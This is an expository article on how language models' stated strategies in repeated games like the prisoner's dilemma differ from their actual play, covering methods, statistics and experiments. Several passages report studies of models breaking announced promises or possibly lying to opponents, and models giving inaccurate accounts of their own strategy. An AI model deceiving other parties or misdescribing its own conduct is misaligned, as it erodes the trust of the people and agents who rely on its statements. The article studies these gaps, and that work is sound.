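# The gap between language models' stated strategies and their actual play in repeated games

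## Repeated games and the kinds of statement a model can make about its play

Large language models increasingly act for people in settings where other parties act too. Game theory offers a small, well-understood version of such settings called the repeated game, in which the same players play the same game over several rounds and can react to earlier moves. A player's strategy is a rule that gives a move, or the odds of each move, for every history the player could face. Researchers can try to infer a model's strategy from its moves, or they can ask the model, which will readily describe how it plays. That description is the model's stated strategy. The rule that best fits its actual moves is its played strategy, and the two can differ.

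Suppose a researcher asks a model how it plays, and it answers that it plays tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move. In a ten-round game, both sides cooperate in rounds 1 and 2, and the other player defects only in round 3. Tit-for-tat calls for one defection in reply, in round 4. The model defects in round 4 and in every round after it, so its last six moves contradict its answer. This example is invented, but *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023) reports similar play by OpenAI's GPT-4, which would not cooperate again after a single defection.

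### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The game in the example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0.

Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does: 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. If both players therefore defect, each gets 1 point, though each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium of the single game, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing alone. For the repeated game, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, add the condition that the two players' combined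 points when one defects and the other cooperates (5 + 0) must be less than their combined points when both cooperate (3 + 3). Otherwise the players could do as well or better by taking turns exploiting each other.

Repetition can support cooperation because a defection now may cost something later. In the setting that Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, treat as typical, the game ends after each round with some probability *w*. Take an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. The game lasts 1/*w* rounds on average, so steady cooperation earns 3/*w*. Defecting at once earns 5, and then 1 point in each later round, of which there are (1 − *w*)/*w* on average. Cooperation does at least as well when

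3/*w* ≥ 5 + (1 − *w*)/*w*,

which reduces to *w* ≤ 1/2. If the game has a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each round, steady cooperation is worth 30 points and immediate defection 14.

A known last round undermines cooperation. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so a player who cares only about points defects there. The round before it then has no future cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters who want to allow cooperation therefore keep the end uncertain. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, stop every game after thirty rounds but tell the model only that another round is likely. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tell it the exact chance that the match will end, which they set at 10, 25 or 75 percent. The horizon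 also affects how to interpret a model's stated strategy. If a model says it plays tit-for-tat without knowing how long the game will last, and then defects in the announced last round, it has departed from tit-for-tat, but it might have stated this exception if the question had mentioned the last round.

### The named strategies

Each round can end in four ways, so a complete strategy for ten rounds must cover 349,525 possible histories, counting the empty one at the start. Nobody states a strategy at that length, and most well-known strategies depend only on the previous round. These memory-one strategies can be written as five numbers, which give the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round: (first; CC, CD, DC, DD). The player's own move comes first in each pair, so CD means that the player cooperated and the other side defected.

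| Strategy | Rule | Memory-one vector |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | (1; 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Always defect | Defect in every round | (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but forgive a defection with probability *q* | (1; 1, *q*, 1, *q*) |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for good | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) |
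| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeat the last move after a good payoff (3 or 5), change it after a bad one (0 or 1) | (1; 1, 0, 0, 1) |

Generous tit-for-tat is the only one of these that involves chance. Its name doesn't specify the forgiveness rate, which Payne and Alloui-Cros set at 10 percent, so a model's statement that it plays generous tit-for-tat is incomplete. Two descriptions can also sound different but give the same rule. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) defines win-stay, lose-shift as cooperating whenever the two players' last moves matched, which yields the same vector without mentioning wins or losses.

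A player using the full grim trigger rule must remember whether the other player has ever defected. The memory-one version doesn't need this history, because after the first defection the player's own last move is always D, and the vector prescribes D after both DC and DD. The two versions differ only when a player makes a mistake. A player who follows the vector and defects once by mistake never cooperates again, even if the other player has never defected.

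Tit-for-tat is a weaker deterrent than grim trigger because it resumes cooperating once the opponent does. An opponent can defect once for 5 points, cooperate in the next round for 0 while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. With these payoffs, that beats two rounds of 3 points when *w*, the probability that the game stops after each round, is above 1/3. Grim trigger deters defection for *w* up to 1/2.

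The vectors also show that the model's moves in the opening example fit both grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift equally well. Under win-stay, lose-shift, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points, which counts as a win, so the player keeps defecting. A round of mutual defection would distinguish the two strategies, because win-stay, lose-shift would then return to cooperation and grim trigger would not. The model did not play tit-for-tat, but its moves are not enough to identify the strategy it did play.

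Two other games are relevant to statements about trust or fairness. In the trust game, one player decides how much of a sum to send to another, and the experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three. The receiver then decides how much, if any, to send back. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

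### How a language model produces a move

A human player who announces a strategy and then plays is the same person throughout and remembers the announcement, but language-model experiments seldom have this continuity. In a typical set-up, a program sends the model a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and a log of earlier rounds. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, the software draws one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The program then finds the chosen option in the reply, adds it to the log and builds the next prompt. In one such prompt, from *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the options are called "action A" and "action B", and the log lists both players' actions and the model's own points for each past round.

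The model normally keeps nothing from one request to the next, so its only record of the game is the history the experimenter supplies. That history covered up to twenty past moves in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the last ten rounds in Das and Dube's games, and only the previous round in the basic experiment by Pal and colleagues.

The drawing step is random, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely fragments. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, used a temperature of 0.7 and played every game a hundred times to average out the variation. Some variation can remain even at a temperature of zero. Pal and colleagues put the same first-round question to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fifty times at that setting and got cooperation 41 times. Some recorded moves come from the program running the game rather than from the model. In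 the simulations of *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the program enters a defection whenever it cannot read a valid action from the reply after one retry.

A model produces statements about its strategy the same way it produces moves, by sampling text in response to a prompt. If a researcher asks about strategy in one conversation and runs the game in another, the game prompts don't include the model's answer, so the only link between the statement and the play is that the same trained model produced both.

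Experimenters can link a model's statements more closely to its moves. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) uses one prompt to collect messages from two copies of a model, then copies those messages into a second prompt that asks for their moves. Other studies ask for the statement and the move in a single reply. Even then, the statement only changes the probabilities of the text that follows, so a model can still defect after promising to cooperate.

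### What a mismatch can mean

A move that does not fit a model's statement has four main explanations. The first is poor self-knowledge, where the statement never described how the model plays. The second is poor execution, where the statement describes the rule behind the moves but the model misreads the log or confuses the options. For example, Ufeoshi and colleagues quote a message in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invites its opponent to cooperate but names the option that stood for defection. The third is a change of plan, where the statement was accurate when the model made it but something later altered the choice. The fourth is deception, where the statement serves to make another player expect a move that the model was already set not to make.

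These terms come from human psychology, but using them here does not require settling whether models have intentions. In principle, each of the four explanations predicts a different pattern in the data. A model with poor self-knowledge should describe its strategy consistently but play by a different, equally consistent rule. Errors of execution should be more scattered and become rarer when the prompt is clearer. If the model has changed its plan, asking it again just before the move should produce a new statement that matches the move. A case for deception requires a private statement that agrees with the move and a public one that does not. In practice the patterns overlap, and few experiments collect enough data to separate all four.

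### Six kinds of statement

Which explanation for a mismatch between statement and play is plausible depends a good deal on what sort of statement the model made. The vaguest sort is a *general self-description*, which answers a question like "How do you play repeated games?" without referring to a particular game. In a *professed norm*, the model says what is fair or right, such as an even split, without directly claiming to act that way. A self-description that does not match play suggests poor self-knowledge. A mismatch with a norm is weaker evidence of this, since one can sincerely hold a standard and fall short of it. Both sorts of statement also tend to be loose, as with "cooperative but firm", which rules out very few moves.

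A *forecast* is easier to prove wrong, because it names moves or a rate of cooperation that can be checked against the actual play. A forecast about a game is partly a forecast about the opponent, so a failed one doesn't necessarily show poor self-knowledge, though that is again the first explanation to consider. A model that predicts it will cooperate in eight rounds out of ten but cooperates in only three may have misjudged itself, or it may have faced an opponent that defected from the start.

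A *case-by-case plan* removes that excuse by specifying the circumstances. Pal and colleagues ask the model for a move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round. They repeat each case fifty times, and the five resulting cooperation rates form a memory-one vector. Each request looks like an ordinary round, and the researchers assemble the plan from the replies, so the model never states the strategy as a whole. If the model then acts differently after the same outcome in a real game, poor execution is the natural explanation, but the model usually sees a longer log in a real game and may be responding to rounds that the plan left out.

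A *written policy* is a full rule that the model composes in advance, in prose or as a computer program. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis and colleagues had models write strategies with an aggressive, neutral or cooperative attitude and convert them into code. They then ran 75 of the programs against each other to check that the attitudes showed up in play. When the code makes the moves, play matches the policy unless there is a bug, but researchers still have to check that the code matches the description. When the model itself has to follow its policy round by round, departures look like poor execution, or like a change of plan if something happened in the game that the policy did not cover.

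*Reasoning before a move* is the kind of statement closest to the action. Payne and Alloui-Cros ask for a rationale and then a single letter, all in one reply. If the rationale supports cooperation but the letter is D, the mismatch could be a slip at the last step, or a failure of self-knowledge if the written argument never determined the choice. Das and Dube take the second possibility seriously enough to examine the model's internals as well as its text. The prompt in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) lists an action, a message and the reasoning, in that order. A model that fills in the fields in order commits to its action before it writes any of the requested reasoning, and Fontana and colleagues point out that an explanation requested for an answer is only a justification after the fact.

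An *announcement* is a non-binding statement to the other players about one's coming move. Of the six kinds of statement, it is the only one addressed to another player, so only it can mislead an opponent directly. *When Agents Lie* (2026) separates the private plan, the public announcement and the final action, so a lie can be distinguished from a later change of mind. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), the experimenters assign the announcements, so a deviation shows that a model will break a promise made in its name, but not whether it would make a promise intending to break it.

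Even a seemingly simple case can be hard to classify. In one exchange that Ufeoshi and colleagues print, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 proposes that both players cooperate, and another copy proposes that both defect. The first copy sees the second's proposal before moving, then defects, while the second cooperates. The moves fit a successful lie by the first copy, but they are also what one would expect if each copy had dropped its own proposal and adopted its partner's.

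## How a played strategy is inferred and compared with a stated one

To test whether a model plays the strategy it stated, a researcher settles on one interpretation of the statement, works out which move it prescribes after every possible history, records a match, and counts the rounds in which the model made a different move. Any of these steps can produce an apparent gap where there is none or hide a real one.

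### From a statement to a count of deviations

The researcher should turn the stated strategy into a rule before looking at the moves, so that loose wording can't be interpreted to fit them afterwards. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) classified messages from human players who chatted with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against it. They drew up a codebook whose categories were the strategies of the repeated game, sorted every message with a fixed set of text rules, and checked the sorting against human coders. Most messages contained no strategy. About one in five human statements set out an explicit rule when people could chat only before the first round, compared with about 3 percent when they could chat before every round.

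A researcher can score a partial statement in the rounds it covers and ignore the others. For example, "I'll cooperate as long as you do" specifies a move for rounds after the other player cooperates, but not for other rounds.

Once there is a rule, it prescribes a move for each round. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, find this move with a lookup table. They label each round by the outcome of the previous one, look up the move that a given strategy prescribes after that outcome, and count the rounds in which the model chose the other move. If a match of *n* rounds has *k* such rounds, the deviation rate is *k*/*n*.

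Even a model that really does follow its stated rule may not score zero, since its moves come from random sampling. The usual assumption is that in each round the player makes the prescribed move with probability 1 − *e* and slips with probability *e*, independently of the other rounds. The likelihood of the player's moves in a match with *k* deviations in *n* rounds is then

*e*^*k* (1 − *e*)^(*n* − *k*).

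If a player follows its stated strategy but has a 5 percent chance of slipping in each round, its chance of completing ten rounds without a slip is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. It therefore deviates at least once in about 40 percent of ten-round matches, at least twice in about 9 percent, and at least three times in about 1 percent. Three deviations in one match would thus be evidence of a gap between the stated and played strategies, but a single deviation hardly is.

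The formula assumes that slips occur at random. Suppose a model deviates only once in each of twenty matches, but always just after the same outcome. Its deviation rate is low, but it is following a different rule for that outcome rather than slipping, and a researcher who reports only the rate will miss this.

### Branches that a match never tests

Against an opponent who always cooperates, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and always-cooperate all cooperate in every round. A model that does the same could claim any of the four and score a deviation rate of zero. The table shows the moves each strategy makes against an opponent who plays CCDCDC instead, and compares them with the moves of a model that played CCCDDD.

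| Strategy | Its moves against C C D C D C | Rounds in which CCCDDD deviates from it | Likelihood of CCCDDD if *e* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CCCDCD | Round 5 | 0.039 |
| Grim trigger | CCCDDD | None | 0.735 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CCCDDC | Round 6 | 0.039 |
| Always cooperate | CCCCCC | Rounds 4, 5 and 6 | 0.0001 |

The opponent's defection in round 3 distinguishes always cooperate from the other strategies. The opponent cooperates again in round 4, which distinguishes tit-for-tat, because it cooperates in round 5 while the other two keep defecting. The opponent also defects in round 5, and the two remaining strategies respond differently to that mutual defection in round 6.

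If the model had said that it plays tit-for-tat, its moves would match the stated rule in five of six rounds, or 83 percent. They match grim trigger in all six, so grim trigger fits better than tit-for-tat with a little noise. With a slip rate of 5 percent, each extra deviation divides the likelihood by 0.95/0.05, so these moves are 19 times as likely under grim trigger as under tit-for-tat. At a slip rate of 20 percent the factor is only 4, so it takes more matches to tell two rules apart when play is noisier.

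The deviation rate also depends heavily on what the opponent does next. If the opponent cooperates for ten more rounds and the model keeps defecting, the model will have deviated from tit-for-tat in 11 of 16 rounds (69 percent). If the opponent defects for those ten rounds, the model will have deviated in 2 of 16 (13 percent), even though its stated strategy and the rule it follows are the same. Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether a model follows its stated strategy, unless the reader also knows which parts of the strategy the match tested.

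An untested branch is a part of a stated strategy that covers a situation that never arises in a match. It is usually the response to defection, which can't be observed if nobody defects. Anwar and Georgalos had to analyze such branches separately to find that their human participants almost always kept promises to cooperate, but carried out threats to punish only about half the time when the partner defected. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so a single follow-through rate over all rounds would mostly have measured the kept promises.

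When models play each other, some branches of their strategies often go untested. Pal and colleagues paired five models in games that they described as lasting at least ten rounds, and every player cooperated in every round, even though the models' case-by-case answers had implied several strategies. A program that plays a fixed strategy is a better opponent for testing those branches. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses such programs, partly so that differences between models can't come from opponents adapting to them.

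Even a well-chosen sequence of opponent moves can fail to distinguish two strategies. Against C C D C D C, a player who follows tit-for-tat never reaches a round of mutual defection. The player's moves are therefore identical to those of Forgiver, a strategy that defects after being exploited and cooperates otherwise, even after mutual defection. To tell them apart, the opponent has to defect twice in a row, after which tit-for-tat defects and Forgiver cooperates.

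The experimenter also controls only the opponent's moves. If a model never defects, its play can't show how it would behave after defecting against a cooperating opponent. The experimenter can test that case only by presenting it as a hypothetical previous round, as Pal and colleagues do in their case-by-case prompts, which is not quite the same as observing play.

The number of rounds needed to infer a strategy depends on the kind of strategy. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) treats the same problem from the player's side, where a model must infer a hidden opponent's strategy. If that strategy is deterministic and can be written as a machine with a fixed number of internal states, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions. If the strategy involves chance,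 the number grows with the inverse square of the desired margin of error, so halving the margin takes four times as many observations. The first result assumes that the learner can choose what to test, so a researcher who can't choose the model's own moves will often need more observations.

### Estimating a mixture of strategies

Counting deviations can show that a statement fails, but not what the model played instead. For human players, economists often answer this with the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. The researcher first lists candidate strategies. For every player *i* and candidate *k*, a program counts the deviations *d*(*i*, *k*) over the *n*(*i*) rounds that the player played. It then searches for a slip rate *e* and a set of shares π(*k*), which add up to one, that together maximize

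Σ over *i* of ln [ Σ over *k* of π(*k*) · *e*^*d*(*i*, *k*) · (1 − *e*)^(*n*(*i*) − *d*(*i*, *k*)) ].

The expression in square brackets is the likelihood of one player's moves if that player's strategy is drawn at random from the candidates, with the shares as probabilities. Adding the logarithms of these likelihoods across players gives a single score. A candidate gets a large share if it explains many players' moves with few slips.

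With a language model, the "players" are usually repeated matches by the same model, so an apparent mix of strategies may be a single rule that involves chance. Suppose that in ten matches against C C D C D C a model plays CCCDDD seven times and CCCDCD three times. The estimate would be 70 percent grim trigger and 30 percent tit-for-tat, with no slips. But the same record would arise on average from a single rule that behaves like grim trigger, except that it returns to cooperation with probability 0.3 after a round in which it defected and the opponent cooperated. The method can't identify that rule unless it is on the list of candidates. Longer matches would help, because a player that had drawn tit-for-tat at the start would return to cooperation after every such round, while the single rule would do so only some of the time.

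Fontana and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024, using Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. The models played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1. The candidate strategies were always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection, grim trigger, win-stay, lose-shift, and two random strategies. The researchers scored each game separately and then averaged the scores, which did not have to add up to one. The averages therefore measure how closely play resembled each strategy, not the share of games that followed it.

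Grim trigger best described how Llama 3 played against every kind of opponent. It also fitted Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 when the opponent's probability of cooperating was 0.6 or lower, but above that, always cooperating fitted better. No other candidate strategy described any of the three models well.

These labels need careful reading for two reasons. First, an opponent who cooperates half the time will, on average, defect for the first time in round 2. From then on grim trigger only defects, so over 100 rounds it differs from always defect in about two moves. A grim trigger label from such a game therefore means that the model opened with cooperation and then mostly defected, which is weak evidence that a defection triggered the change. Second, a player with one strategy should keep the same label against every opponent. When the label switches from grim trigger to always cooperate as opponents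 become more cooperative, neither strategy can be the whole rule. Llama 2 may have been responding to something like the opponent's overall rate of cooperation, which none of the candidate strategies did.

Anwar and Georgalos had a similar difficulty with GPT-5.2. Their games lasted five rounds on average, and they tested only six candidate strategies because a longer list would have overfitted such short histories. Tit-for-tat was estimated to be the model's most common strategy in all three of their human-AI treatments. Its share was 47 percent, against 43 percent for grim trigger, when people could chat with the model only before the first round, and 64 and 90 percent in the other two treatments. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the variation to the different histories the model faced rather than to a change in the model. A researcher who had asked GPT-5.2 for its strategy beforehand could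 therefore have reported a close match or a poor one, depending on the treatment.

### Classifiers trained on known strategies

Another approach is to train a classifier on games whose strategies are known and then apply it to a model's games. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) generated matches by four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift), some without errors and some with a 5 percent error rate. Simpler classifiers were more than 90 percent accurate on error-free games but less accurate on games with errors. The best classifier was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. It was still about 94 percent accurate on games with errors.

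They then kept only the games in which the network gave a single strategy a probability above 0.9, and set the others aside as possible cases of new behavior. The network has to divide its probability among four labels, with no option for "none of these", so a high probability shows only that one label fits much better than the other three. A game that follows none of the four strategies can therefore still pass the threshold.

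The 2025 paper also adds a rule-based step that assigns every strategy consistent with the moves, because a single label fails when several strategies fit. Win-stay, lose-shift made up 46.5 percent of the strategies it found for Llama 3.1 405B. But a game of unbroken mutual cooperation is consistent with three of the four strategies, so it can add to the win-stay, lose-shift total even though the model never lost a round or changed its move.

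The group's 2026 study drops the confidence threshold and separates exact matching from the network's predictions. For each game, a program first finds every strategy that would have produced exactly the recorded moves. If only one strategy fits, it becomes the label. If several fit, the network selects one of them, and if none fit, the network alone determines the label. On synthetic games with slip rates of zero and 5 percent, the new network is wrong 1.5 percent of the time. Its error rate rises to 6.4 percent at a 10 percent slip rate and 18.9 percent at a 20 percent slip rate, neither of which was in its training data. The synthetic players faced random opponents, whose moves tend to reach every branch of a strategy. The real games were between two copies of the same model, so the network's accuracy on them may well be lower.

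The study covers 12,000 ten-round games played by six models, giving 24,000 individual records of play. For each label, the table shows the share of records where one strategy, several or none fitted exactly.

| Label | Records | One strategy fits | Several fit | None fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 11,312 | 23.6% | 36.9% | 39.6% |
| Always defect | 7,439 | 35.6% | 0.0% | 64.4% |
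| Tit-for-tat | 2,277 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2,972 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 97.1% |

About 60 percent of the 24,000 records fit none of the four strategies, and only about 120 fit tit-for-tat alone. Huynh and colleagues therefore use the labels to describe which strategy the play most resembles, and do not claim that the models execute the named strategies.

These labels could easily mislead someone comparing them with stated strategies. When several strategies fitted, the network almost always chose "always cooperate". A model that stated tit-for-tat and then cooperated throughout with a cooperative partner would probably get that label too, and would wrongly appear to have contradicted its statement. The list of labels also omits grim trigger. The sequence CCCDDD in the earlier example follows grim trigger perfectly, but this system would find no exact match and would have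 to give it a different label.

The number of rounds that violate the nearest strategy is more useful because it needs no trained network. Its average ranged from 0.7 rounds in ten for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 2.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. If all those deviations were slips, the slip rates would range from 7 to 21 percent, though Huynh and colleagues note that the deviations also reflect prompt effects and reasoning about the end of the game. The rate for the two models with the highest average is at the limit of the noise levels on which Huynh and colleagues tested the network.

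The program picks the nearest strategy after seeing the moves, so any strategy that a model had named in advance from the same four would have matched them no better, and usually worse. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had named one of the four before every game, its average deviation rate would therefore have been at least 21 percent.

Play that fits no name can still be informative about a statement. Huynh and colleagues estimate how much a model's cooperation depends on its partner's last move and how much on its own. Write *p*CD for the probability of cooperating after the model cooperated and the partner defected, and likewise for the other outcomes. The effect of the partner's move is

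(*p*CC + *p*DC − *p*CD − *p*DD) / 2,

and the effect of the model's own move is

(*p*CC + *p*CD − *p*DC − *p*DD) / 2.

In tit-for-tat, the partner's last move has an effect of 1 on the player's next move, and the player's own last move has an effect of 0. In all five models in the main analysis, the model's own last move had the larger effect, though only narrowly for Claude Haiku 4.5. In Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, the effect of the partner's last move was negative. Any of these models would have been wrong, on average in these games, to claim that it mainly mirrors its partner, whatever label the classifier gave it.

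### Controls that a claimed gap needs

Even if a researcher has chosen a good opponent and found a deviation rate too high to be explained by slips, the gap could still be an artifact of the experiment in several ways.

Stated strategies need to be sampled repeatedly, just as moves do. A model might name tit-for-tat in 60 percent of conversations and grim trigger in 40 percent, and play them in the same proportions. If each statement and each match came from separate conversations, they would disagree in 48 percent of pairs, even though the model's statements matched its play overall. Comparing a single statement with a hundred matches would not show that overall match. Each move in a match also affects the next, so the rounds are not independent observations, and Huynh and colleagues therefore resample whole games when they calculate uncertainty. They also reran part of the experiment with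 Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and its cooperation rate changed by at most 3.8 percentage points.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's play far more than rerunning it does. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* gives models the same description of a strategic, payoff-maximizing player as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition, changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points and another model's by one point. Huynh and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they multiplied all the payoffs by a constant, which doesn't change the moves of any named strategy. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 percent of rounds at the smallest scale and in 91 percent at one of the larger ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37 and 45 percent.

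A question about strategy is nearly always worded differently from a request for a move, so some disagreement between the answers may come from the wording alone. A fair test compares this disagreement with how much the model's moves differ between equivalent prompts. If rewording the game changes the moves by as much, the researcher has found that the model's play is unstable, not that its self-description is false.

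Action labels need a similar check. Many experiments avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect" because of their moral overtones, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the options blue and yellow. A model may still prefer a particular word or whichever option comes first. In that study's prompt for games against the same opponent, blue is both the first option and the cooperative one, so a model that favored the first option would look cooperative. Swapping the labels in half of the matches, and the order as well, would distinguish a preference for cooperation from a preference for a word or position.

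A model may also misunderstand the game. To test for this, Fontana and colleagues asked models at every round about the payoffs, what each player had done in a given round, and how many points each had so far. Most accuracies were between 80 and 100 percent. Llama 2 did much worse on point totals until the prompt supplied them, because it had to add up the scores itself. Its play also depended on how much history the prompt included. Against an opponent who always defected, Llama 2 soon stopped cooperating, but with the full history it drifted back and was cooperating fully after round 50. With only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. If it had said that it stops cooperating with persistent defectors, the accuracy of that statement would have depended on the length of the history in the prompt.

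A model can know the payoffs and still use a word differently from the experimenter, so questions about payoffs do not catch every misunderstanding. Huynh and colleagues told some players "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish". Qwen3 235B chose the cooperative option in 7 percent of rounds under the first instruction and in 80 percent under the second. They think the most likely explanation is that the prompt's story about prisoners doesn't specify whether to cooperate with the other prisoner or with the interrogators. If that is right, a model could sincerely say "I cooperate" and then choose what the experimenter has coded as defection. Asking the model before the match which option it means by "cooperate" would settle this.

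Researchers also need to control for when they ask the model to state its strategy. A statement made before play, in the same conversation, may change the moves that follow. A statement made afterwards can draw on the log, so an accurate one may only show that the model can summarize a record. Researchers can therefore run some matches with no statement, some with a statement beforehand and some with one afterwards. Comparing the first two groups shows whether asking changed the play. To check the statements made afterwards, researchers can give the same log to a model that took no part in the game and ask it to describe the player's strategy. If its description is just as accurate, the player's own account is no evidence that the player has special access to how it chose its moves.

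## Case-by-case plans compared with play in full games

Researchers can study how someone responds to a defection by waiting for one to happen or by asking about it beforehand. Experimental economists call the first approach the direct-response method. Participants decide when their turn comes, knowing what has happened so far. The second is the strategy method, in which participants say in advance what they would do in every situation they might face, and the experimenter applies the answer for the situation that arises. In an ultimatum game played this way, the responder says whether they would accept each possible offer before learning the real one.

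The strategy method gives far more data on situations that rarely arise than direct responses do. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game in which a first player could end the game or hand the decision to a second player. Only 5 of 66 first players handed it over. The strategy method yielded 66 decisions by second players instead of the 5 that direct responses would have yielded.

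The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the method in 1967. His participants first played the game, then wrote complete strategies, which they could revise. Most later versions skip the practice and collect only the conditional choices. Standard game theory predicts the same decisions from conditional choices as from ordinary play, but there are psychological reasons to doubt this. An imagined defection may provoke less anger than a real one, and people who must cover every case may think about each one differently from people who deal only with the cases that arise.

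### Human plans and human play

Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference in behavior, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. One of the sixteen, by Reuben and Suetens, used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first in each round, and cooperation rates were almost identical under both methods. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, 2025) later found no significant difference in cooperation when the same people played a sequential prisoner's dilemma under both methods. They played in groups of five, and some of them did not know their place in the order.

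Punishment is the main exception. In all five studies that Brandts and Charness compared on this point, people punished or rejected less under the strategy method than when they responded to actual moves. In one study, players could pay to punish a partner who had sent a misleading message and then acted against them. Twenty-eight percent planned to punish, but 56 percent did so when faced with the choice. In another, 42 percent punished a selfish move when it happened, but nobody planned to under the strategy method. Five studies are few, but the finding matters for repeated games because tit-for-tat differs from always cooperating only in that it punishes defection.

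Most of these studies compare averages, which can hide people who depart from their own plans. In a trust game in the survey, 12 of 80 responders changed their planned repayment once they learned what the first player had done. Half raised it and half lowered it, so there was no overall bias. Offerman and colleagues compared each participant's choice with the strategy that participant had submitted, in a game where each player's payoff depended on the next player's choice. Three of 31 choices departed from the strategy. When the experimenters recommended grim trigger, 8 of 30 did, typically because participants adopted the recommendation and then cooperated when it called for defection. These participants were more lenient than their plans, while people in the punishment studies were harsher, so a researcher can't correct human plans simply by assuming more retaliation.

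The way people are asked for a plan can also change the plan they give. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a game in which two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a sum, which ends the game, or passes. Participants played six such games in three ways: deciding turn by turn, choosing "take" or "pass" in advance for each of their turns (the full strategy method), or naming only the turn at which they would take (the reduced strategy method). Games ended later under the reduced method. The full method and turn-by-turn play differed significantly in only one of the six games.

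Hu and colleagues explain this with a model in which the least sophisticated players choose at random and everyone else responds to players they believe to be less sophisticated than themselves. Suppose a player has three turns. A random player who decides turn by turn takes at the first turn with probability 1/2. The probability is the same for one who picks among the eight full plans, half of which involve taking at the first turn. But there are only four reduced plans (take at the first, second or third turn, or never), so a random player who picks among those takes at the first turn with probability 1/4. Passing is then safer for the opponent, and the game lasts longer. A similar effect could occur in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if one researcher asks players how they would respond to each outcome and another asks in which round they would first defect.

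In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, evidence suggests that people's plans resemble their play, at least in aggregate. In *Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2019), Dal Bó and Fréchette paid participants to play and elicited their strategies, in one version as memory-one strategies. According to Gill and Rosokha's *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), the resulting mix of strategies was similar to the mix that researchers estimate from round-by-round play. This supports using plans to describe a population, but it doesn't show that each person would have followed their own plan. Gill and Rosokha's data can't show this either, because their 394 students chose one of ten strategies before each game and the computer then carried it out, so nobody could depart from it by mistake or by choice.

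### Five models in five situations

Pal and colleagues put their case-by-case questions to five models from 2024 and 2025. They gave each model the usual payoffs, labelled cooperation L and defection R, told it that the interaction would last "several rounds", and asked for one letter with no explanation. The table gives the resulting memory-one vectors as counts of cooperation in 50 trials.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Nearest named strategy |
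|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift (loosely) |
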